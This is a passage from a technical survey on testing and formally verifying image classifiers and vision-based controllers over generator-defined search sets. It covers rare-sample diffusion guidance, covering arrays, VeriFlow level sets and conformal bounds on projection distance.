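None of these studies deliberately removes a known kind of input from a generator and measures how much more robust the tested model then appears, but each has part of what such an experiment needs. The runway study has a generator with a known omission but no safety result for it. FONTS has a complete description of the real inputs, and the corruption study has three kinds of alteration that the generator never learned. Fijalkow and Gupta's comparison of a plain GAN with one trained on tilted and shifted digits resembles such an experiment, but they did not deliberately remove anything.

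The FONTS dataset would be convenient for measuring how much false assurance a gap in a generator causes. An experimenter could pick a group of fonts, such as the slanted ones, and train a classifier that reliably misreads them. They would then train two generators, one on all the fonts and one without the slanted ones, and run the same search over both with the same budget. The true failure rate on slanted letters is easy to measure because the dataset can supply as many as needed. The difference between the two search results would be the false assurance caused by leaving out the slanted fonts.

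Removing fonts leaves the second generator with less training data, so the first generator's training set should lose an equal number of randomly chosen letters. The second generator might still produce slanted letters, because a shear can make an upright letter look slanted. Measuring projection distances from real slanted letters to the second generator's outputs would show whether the omission had worked.

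Another useful experiment would be to remove 90% and 99% of the slanted letters, as well as all of them. A random search should find fewer failures as the letters become rarer, while a gradient search or a proof might be unaffected until the generator can no longer draw them. If so, a tester could tolerate a generator that under-produces some inputs, as long as the search was good enough. If gradient search did almost as badly as random search, rare inputs would be nearly as dangerous as unreachable ones.

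The same experiment could test coverage metrics. Researchers could compute recall, the coverage metric and the largest projection distance for each version of the generator, and see which of them gives a warning before the search starts to miss the failure. The tests described earlier check whether a score falls when part of the data disappears, but a tester needs to know whether it falls far enough to cast doubt on a particular claim of robustness.

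An even simpler version of this test is possible for the runway, because Katz and colleagues published their code and the collapsed generator has the same size and design as the one they verified. Repeating the proof with a generator that draws no dashes would show which cells change from inconclusive to safe. Running the controller on real simulator images from those cells would then show whether any of them are actually dangerous.

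## Widening the search set and stating what was covered

The remedy for a missing input depends on why it is missing. If the generator can draw barred sevens but rarely does, the tester needs a better way to choose latent codes. If the tester's settings rule them out, the settings have to change. If no latent code produces them, they have to come from a source other than the generator. If the search could have reached them but missed them, it only has to be more thorough, with more starting points or, in a small latent space, a proof that covers every code.

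### Steering a sampler towards rare images

Diffusion models can probably make many kinds of images that ordinary sampling rarely produces. In *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models*, Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues (2022) compared generated images with real ones from crowded and sparse parts of the data. The diffusion model's samples were much more varied than BigGAN's, but ordinary sampling rarely reached the sparse parts. Their method guides the sampler there, and they report that the resulting images are new and realistic. Um and colleagues (2023) proposed a similar method for generating what they call minority samples.

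Guidance of this sort adds a second push to each denoising step. Besides removing some of the predicted noise, the sampler moves the image slightly in whichever direction raises a score for being unusual. Ideally, it then draws images in proportion to

p(x) · w(x)

where p is the model's own distribution and w is larger for rarer images. If w raises barred sevens from 0.01% of the output to 1%, the tester needs about 300 draws instead of 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing one. Turning down classifier-free guidance would not do the same job. At α = 0 the sampler ignores the class label altogether, so a request for a seven could return any digit.

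If the model gives an input zero probability, p(x) = 0, multiplying by any weight w still gives zero, so the search still can't reach that input. A good model also gives malformed images low probability, so a sampler that favors improbable images will produce more malformed ones as well. And if a score is computed from features that don't capture the bar on a seven, weighting by that score won't make barred sevens more common.

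### Covering combinations of latent values

A steered sampler is still random, so afterwards the tester can't say which kinds of rare image it tried. Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, in *CIT4DNN*, choose latent codes systematically, using a method from software testing called combinatorial interaction testing. As *TestifAI* (2026) explains, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of factors, so testers build a covering array, a small set of tests that includes every combination of values for any t of the factors. With three latent numbers that can each be low (0) or high (1), there are eight combinations, but four tests are enough to cover every pair:

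| Test | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of 0 and 1. No test sets all three numbers high, though, so a failure that needs all three high would go unnoticed. A larger value of t would catch it but require more tests. For ten latent numbers with ten intervals each, an array needs at least 100 tests to cover all pairs and at least 1,000 to cover all triples, compared with ten billion to cover every combination.

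CIT4DNN applies this to the latent space of a VAE. According to Guo and colleagues, it divides the space into regions of equal density, then combines them using a "radial constrained" covering array. The constraint matters because equal regions alone would favour ordinary images. Suppose each latent number has five equally likely intervals under a Gaussian. The outermost interval starts at 0.84 and has no upper end, so a value of 0.9 would count as covering it, and the tester might never try a value of 4. The radial constraint solves this by limiting the distance from the centre. With ten Gaussian numbers, only 1% of codes lie more than about 4.8 from the centre, so an array confined to that outer region contains only rare codes.

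In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models*, Dola reports that CIT4DNN's tests achieve "100% test adequacy". The measure of adequacy comes from *Input Distribution Coverage*, by Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, which uses the VAE's latent space as the domain that tests should cover. If the VAE can't generate a barred seven, a set of tests can reach 100% without including one.

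*Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) makes a different criticism, that CIT4DNN looks for rare inputs instead of the tested model's weaknesses, and rare inputs may not reveal any. This is fair if the aim is to find as many failures per test as possible. But a tester could search for those weaknesses by starting gradient searches from the array's codes, which are widely spread.

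### A search set that holds a chosen share of probability

Which inputs the search excludes depends on where the tester draws the boundary of the latent region. A box that limits each latent number separately, like the one Katz and colleagues used, has no fixed relation to how typical an image is. In *VeriFlow*, Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024) designed a normalizing flow that lets the tester choose the boundary by probability.

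Their search set is an upper density level set, which contains every image x with p(x) > t for some threshold t. Lowering t enlarges the set, and t can be chosen so that the set holds exactly any given share of the model's probability. Such a set is hard to search in an ordinary flow. The determinant term in the flow's density formula, which accounts for stretching and squeezing, varies from image to image, so the codes of the most probable images form an irregular region.

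VeriFlow keeps that term constant. It relies mainly on additive coupling layers, which split the numbers into two groups, leave the first group x₁ unchanged and replace the second group x₂ with x₂ + m(x₁), where m is a neural network. Subtracting m(x₁) reverses this step. The layer moves points without changing volume, just as pushing a deck of cards sideways leaves its volume the same. Because the determinant is constant, one image is more probable than another exactly when its code is more probable.

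The latent distribution also has a convenient shape. Its density depends only on the size of the code and falls as the size grows. For the Laplace distribution, size means the L1 norm, |z₁| + |z₂| + ... + |z_d|. The most probable codes then fill a ball around zero, and the search set is

S_q = {F(z) : ‖z‖₁ ≤ r(q)}

where F is the flow and r(q) is the radius that a random code stays within with probability q. Linear inequalities describe this ball, and a flow whose networks use ReLU activations is piecewise linear, so an existing verifier can process the flow and the tested classifier as a single network.

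Abu Zaid and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels, with a separate flow for each digit and classifiers that were about 90% accurate. They used a verifier to find images that a classifier labelled as a 7 or an 8 with low confidence. The verifier returned noise when it searched all images, but recognisable digits when it searched only the set with q = 1%. One can also search the shell between two balls, for instance between q = 90% and q = 99%, to cover unusual digits while leaving out the extreme tail.

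### Why the most typical 1% can look like nothing in the data

However, they report trouble with calibration. Solvers tend to return codes from extreme points of the permitted set, and these codes often produced images unlike the training data, even when the set was supposed to hold only the most typical 1%.

The geometry of high-dimensional balls explains this. With 100 latent numbers from a standard Laplace distribution, the norm is 100 on average. The ball's radius is about 78 for q = 1% and about 125 for q = 99%. Even the smaller ball includes the code with 78 in one position and zeros everywhere else. Any given latent number is that large with a probability of about 10⁻³⁴. Such a code will never have come up in the flow's training, and there is no reason to expect the flow to turn it into a digit.

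Abu Zaid and colleagues had more success with a latent distribution whose norm stays small in any number of dimensions. With their settings, the radius is about 0.85 for q = 1% and 8.7 for q = 99%. But when they ran real digits backwards through the flow, the norms of the resulting codes didn't match the theory under either distribution, especially at the low end.

This mismatch matters because q is a share of the model's probability, which can differ from the share of real data in the set. Suppose that 1% of real sevens are barred but the flow assigns barred sevens only 0.01% of its probability. A set with q = 99% leaves out the least probable 1% of what the flow makes, which is large enough to include every barred seven. The tester could then truthfully report a set that has 99% of the model's probability but contains no barred sevens.

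A flow makes this easy to check. The tester can run 1,000 held-out images backwards through it and count how many codes fall inside the ball. If 940 do, the set holds about 94% of real data, whatever q was. It would be even simpler to use the held-out images to set the radius.

Size is the harder problem, because a flow needs as many latent numbers as the image has pixels. The successful proofs in *VeriFlow* covered only part of the 1% set for a single digit. One of the two verifiers, Marabou, reached its 200-second limit on a region that the other, ERAN, proved correct in 20 milliseconds. A worst-case claim needs a set close to 99% or more, on images with far more than 100 pixels.

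### Giving the latent numbers a physical meaning

Even a well-calibrated probability doesn't tell a buyer which conditions the test included. The braking GAN from the last section had four latent numbers between −0.01 and 0.01, and nobody can translate those numbers into weather or lighting. For their own colour generator, Akinwande and colleagues used a single latent number, the altitude of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. They recorded 13,056 frames from 240 simulated drives, changing the sun's altitude only between drives, and trained the generator to reproduce each frame from the car's distance and the sun's altitude. The distance determines the geometry of the image. The sun's altitude only rescales and shifts the network's feature maps, so it changes how the scene looks without moving anything in it.

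A proof with this generator applies to "every sun altitude between 0 and 90 degrees", as the generator draws it. Readers can also see what the proof omits more easily, because the list of conditions doesn't include rain, fog or darkness, and the training data shows that every frame came from one simulated town. An unlabelled latent space would have the same gaps, but nobody could identify them by reading a list of its variables.

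Naming a condition doesn't guarantee that the generator imitates it well. It might render noon well and a low sun badly, and the published similarity score would hide this difference because it is an average over all altitudes. The 50 held-out drives were spread over the range of altitudes, so one could report the error for each 10-degree band, with five or six drives in each.

Simple scenes can be searched without a learned generator. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) splits a scene into separate objects, bounds how each pixel can change when an object moves or turns, and layers the objects back together. By design, the bounds overestimate the possible changes, so the search set includes every permitted movement. But someone has to describe the scene first, and it's hard to see how anyone would do that for a city street. The method is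 demonstrated on toy control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart.

### Bringing in images that the generator can't make

If no latent code produces a barred seven, the tester needs another source of images. One option is to search several generators and pool the results. A real image's projection distance to the pooled set is the smallest of its distances to the individual sets, so adding a generator can never increase it. Suppose two generators each miss 10% of real inputs. Together they miss 1% if their gaps are independent, but still 10% if the gaps are identical. Independence is unlikely for two generators of the same design trained on the same data. A mixture of three GANs did no better than a single one in the birthday test described earlier, which is a reason to combine different types of generator, such as a GAN and a diffusion model. The tester can measure how much the second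 generator adds by computing the smaller of the two distances for a sample of real images.

Another option is to thicken the search set by allowing small pixel changes around every generated image:

S_r = {G(z) + e : z in Z, ‖e‖ ≤ r}

Katz and colleagues suggested this combination of generated variation and pixel noise as future work for their runway controller. It covers any real image within r of the generator's outputs, so it suits small errors such as blur or a slightly displaced edge, but it is much less suitable for features the generator misses entirely. Reaching a barred seven from a plain one takes an r of about 2.8, and a ball of that size also contains sevens with eight pixels missing from the top stroke, some of which may look more like a 1. The generated image's label is then no longer guaranteed to be correct for every image in the ball.

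Pixel balls around real images, the classic search set, remain a useful supplement because they include whatever appears in the photographs, even if a generator would draw it badly. The tester can concentrate on the real images that the generator reproduces worst, where searching generated images is least useful.

Large image collections can supply real examples of rare things. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* describes ATOM, a tool for testing classifiers that assign several labels to one image. ATOM works out which combinations of labels to test, then uses image search engines to find photographs of them. A collection of 100 million images should have about a thousand examples of something that occurs once in 100,000 images. However, finding them requires someone to think of searching for them and a search engine that can identify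 them. Collections also contain only what people chose to photograph and publish, and the search results still need checking by hand.

### Replacing the data with the generator's version of it

Lin and colleagues (2020) instead moved the data onto the generator's outputs. They replaced each real image x with the nearest output G(z*), so every image in the resulting dataset lies exactly in the search set.

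This is a sensible design for an experiment on whether training against on-manifold failures works, because a poor match between generator and data can no longer confound the result. It doesn't help someone who wants to deploy the classifier on photographs, since the projection deletes what the generator can't make. The church generator that Bau and colleagues studied would remove the tourists from every photograph, so a classifier would pass a test on churches without tourists. Projection can also make labels wrong. Their bedroom generator turned a dining table into something like a bed, so the projected dataset would contain a picture of a bed labeled "table".

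Projection is a useful diagnostic if the tester keeps the original images and runs the classifier on each original and its projection. If the classifier gets many of the projections right but the corresponding originals wrong, the generator is removing something that causes failures, and the image pairs show what it is.

### A distance that holds for 99% of new inputs

Whatever remedies a tester applies, some real inputs will remain outside the search set. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past errors into a limit on future ones, gives a way to state how far outside they are likely to be. The procedure is short:

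1. Fix the generator, the permitted latent region, any truncation or filter, and the method of inversion. Use the exact version that the search will use, since the runway generator lost its dashes when the researchers compressed it.
2. Collect 999 real inputs that played no part in training or tuning any of these.
3. Find the projection distance of each one.
4. Sort the distances and take the 990th smallest. Call it D.

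A new input from the same source then lies within D of the search set with probability at least 99%. If the new input and the other 999 come from the same source in no particular order, the new input's distance is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It exceeds D only if it is among the ten largest, which happens with probability at most 10/1,000. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution or the quality of the generator. A poor generator gives a large D, and an imperfect optimiser can only make it larger.

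In general, with k held-out inputs and an allowed error rate α, one takes the distance with rank ⌈(k + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. The sample size limits the guarantee. With 999 inputs, a 99.9% guarantee already uses the largest distance in the sample, and a 99.99% guarantee would need at least 9,999 inputs.

The 99% is an average over possible samples of 999. A sample that happens to contain few difficult images makes D too small. For about nine samples in ten, the true share of inputs within D will be between 98.4% and 99.5%. A tester who wants more certainty can instead use the 995th smallest distance, which gives about 97% confidence that at least 99% of new inputs lie within it.

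The nine images beyond the 990th distance deserve as much attention as D. A tester can print each one beside its nearest generated image to look for patterns that no score would reveal, such as six of the nine being barred digits.

### What the 99% leaves out

A small subgroup can fall entirely within the remaining 1%. If barred sevens are 0.1% of inputs, every one of them could lie far beyond D without affecting the result. Calibrating important groups separately fixes this, but only for groups that someone has thought of and can find examples of. A 99% statement about barred sevens requires at least 99 of them, and a 95% statement at least 19.

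The argument also assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the old ones. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) recommends robust conformal prediction for cases where they don't, such as moving from a simulator to the real world. This method makes the bound more cautious the larger the shift could be. In the simplest version, if the shift changes the probability of any event by at most 0.5 percentage points, one can aim for 99.5% by taking the 995th distance and still have 99% after the shift. But if 5% of the new images show rain and none of the old ones did, the shift is at least 5 points, and the guarantee for the same distance drops to at most 94.5%. The old images alone are not enough to determine the size of the shift.

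D describes only the generator. To draw a conclusion about the tested model f, the tester must still show that f is right on every image within D of the search set, either by verifying the thickened set S_D or by the margin argument. If f passes, and an image within D always shares the label of its nearest output, then f fails on at most about 1% of new inputs. Testing f directly on a few hundred labelled images would give a similar bound, but the extra work gives a result that covers rare inputs near the search set and a record of which inputs are far from it.

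### What a wider set costs

Extending the search set makes a proof harder. On the grey braking problem, Akinwande and colleagues decided the first 80% of the cells in 160 GPU-hours and needed about 880 more for the rest. They estimate that a full result for the colour version, which has one physical latent number, would take about 3,600 GPU-hours. Adding a second condition such as fog, or pixel noise around every image, would take even more computation.

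A wider set also contains more invalid outputs. If f fails on just one of them, there can be no proof for the whole region containing it, even if f is right about every real image there. So testers who need a proof have an incentive to narrow the set.

Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) remove the latent numbers altogether in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*. Their generator, a deterministic world model, turns each physical state into exactly one image. They argue that latent numbers have no physical meaning, so it's unclear what range to allow, and that any range makes the computed set of images larger than it should be.

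This loses nothing on their three benchmarks, CartPole, MountainCar and Pendulum, because the state fully determines the picture in these simple simulated control problems. On a road, the same distance to an obstacle can give very different images at noon and at dusk, and a deterministic model can produce only one of them. Akinwande and colleagues object that such a model is easier to verify but has no variation to verify over.

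The way Geng and colleagues train their model also affects what it leaves out. Their loss gives dark pixels more weight because the important objects in these scenes are darker than the background, so errors in a pale object would count for less. They also penalize any difference between the controller's responses to the real and generated images. This is a good way to preserve details that the controller uses, but it works only for states in the training data, and it ties the generator to one controller.

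### A published bound on a camera surrogate

Geng and colleagues also provide a conformal bound for a generator that replaces a camera, but they measure the generator's effect on the controlled system instead of the distance between images. They start the real and surrogate systems in the same state, run both for 20 steps, and record the largest gap between their states. A conformal calculation over many starting states gives a bound on this gap that should hold for a new run 95% of the time. They then enlarge the final set of states computed for the surrogate by that bound and check whether the enlarged set still lies within the goal.

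The last two rows of the table show the share of successful starting cells that the method could certify. A cell counts as successful if the real system reached the goal from all 100 starting states sampled in it.

| | CartPole | MountainCar | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% gap, GAN with latent numbers | 1.472 | 0.054 | 0.358 |
| 95% gap, deterministic model | 0.093 | 0.022 | 0.049 |
| Certified, ignoring the gap | 85.2% | 96.4% | 92.9% |
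| Certified, allowing for the gap | 13.0% | 94.1% | 64.6% |

The drop for CartPole occurs because the pole must stay within 12 degrees of upright, about 0.21 radians, and the gap of 0.093 is almost half of that. The 85.2% therefore applies only to the surrogate, and the statistical result for the system with its real camera is just 13.0%. The GAN's gap of 1.472 is seven times the permitted angle, so no cell could pass.

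The 95% applies to a random start from the whole starting region. The other 5% of starts could all lie in the same few cells, so the bound doesn't give 95% confidence in each certified cell. Another version of the paper, which adds a braking problem, certifies only the surrogate and leaves the transfer to the real system for future work.

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* avoids the generator entirely. This 2025 work treats the camera and the network behind it as a single instrument that reports the quantity the controller needs, such as the car's position in its lane, plus an error:

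y = g(x) + v

where x is the true state, g(x) the quantity and v the error. A proof then needs only a limit on v, and conformal prediction supplies one from real measurements, with different limits for different states. A generator can't hide any images from this method, because there is no generator. But the method applies only when the network estimates a few measurable quantities, and its limit on v comes from the conditions in which somebody collected the measurements. If v is large only in rain, and all the measurements come from dry days, the proof will rely on a limit that is too small.
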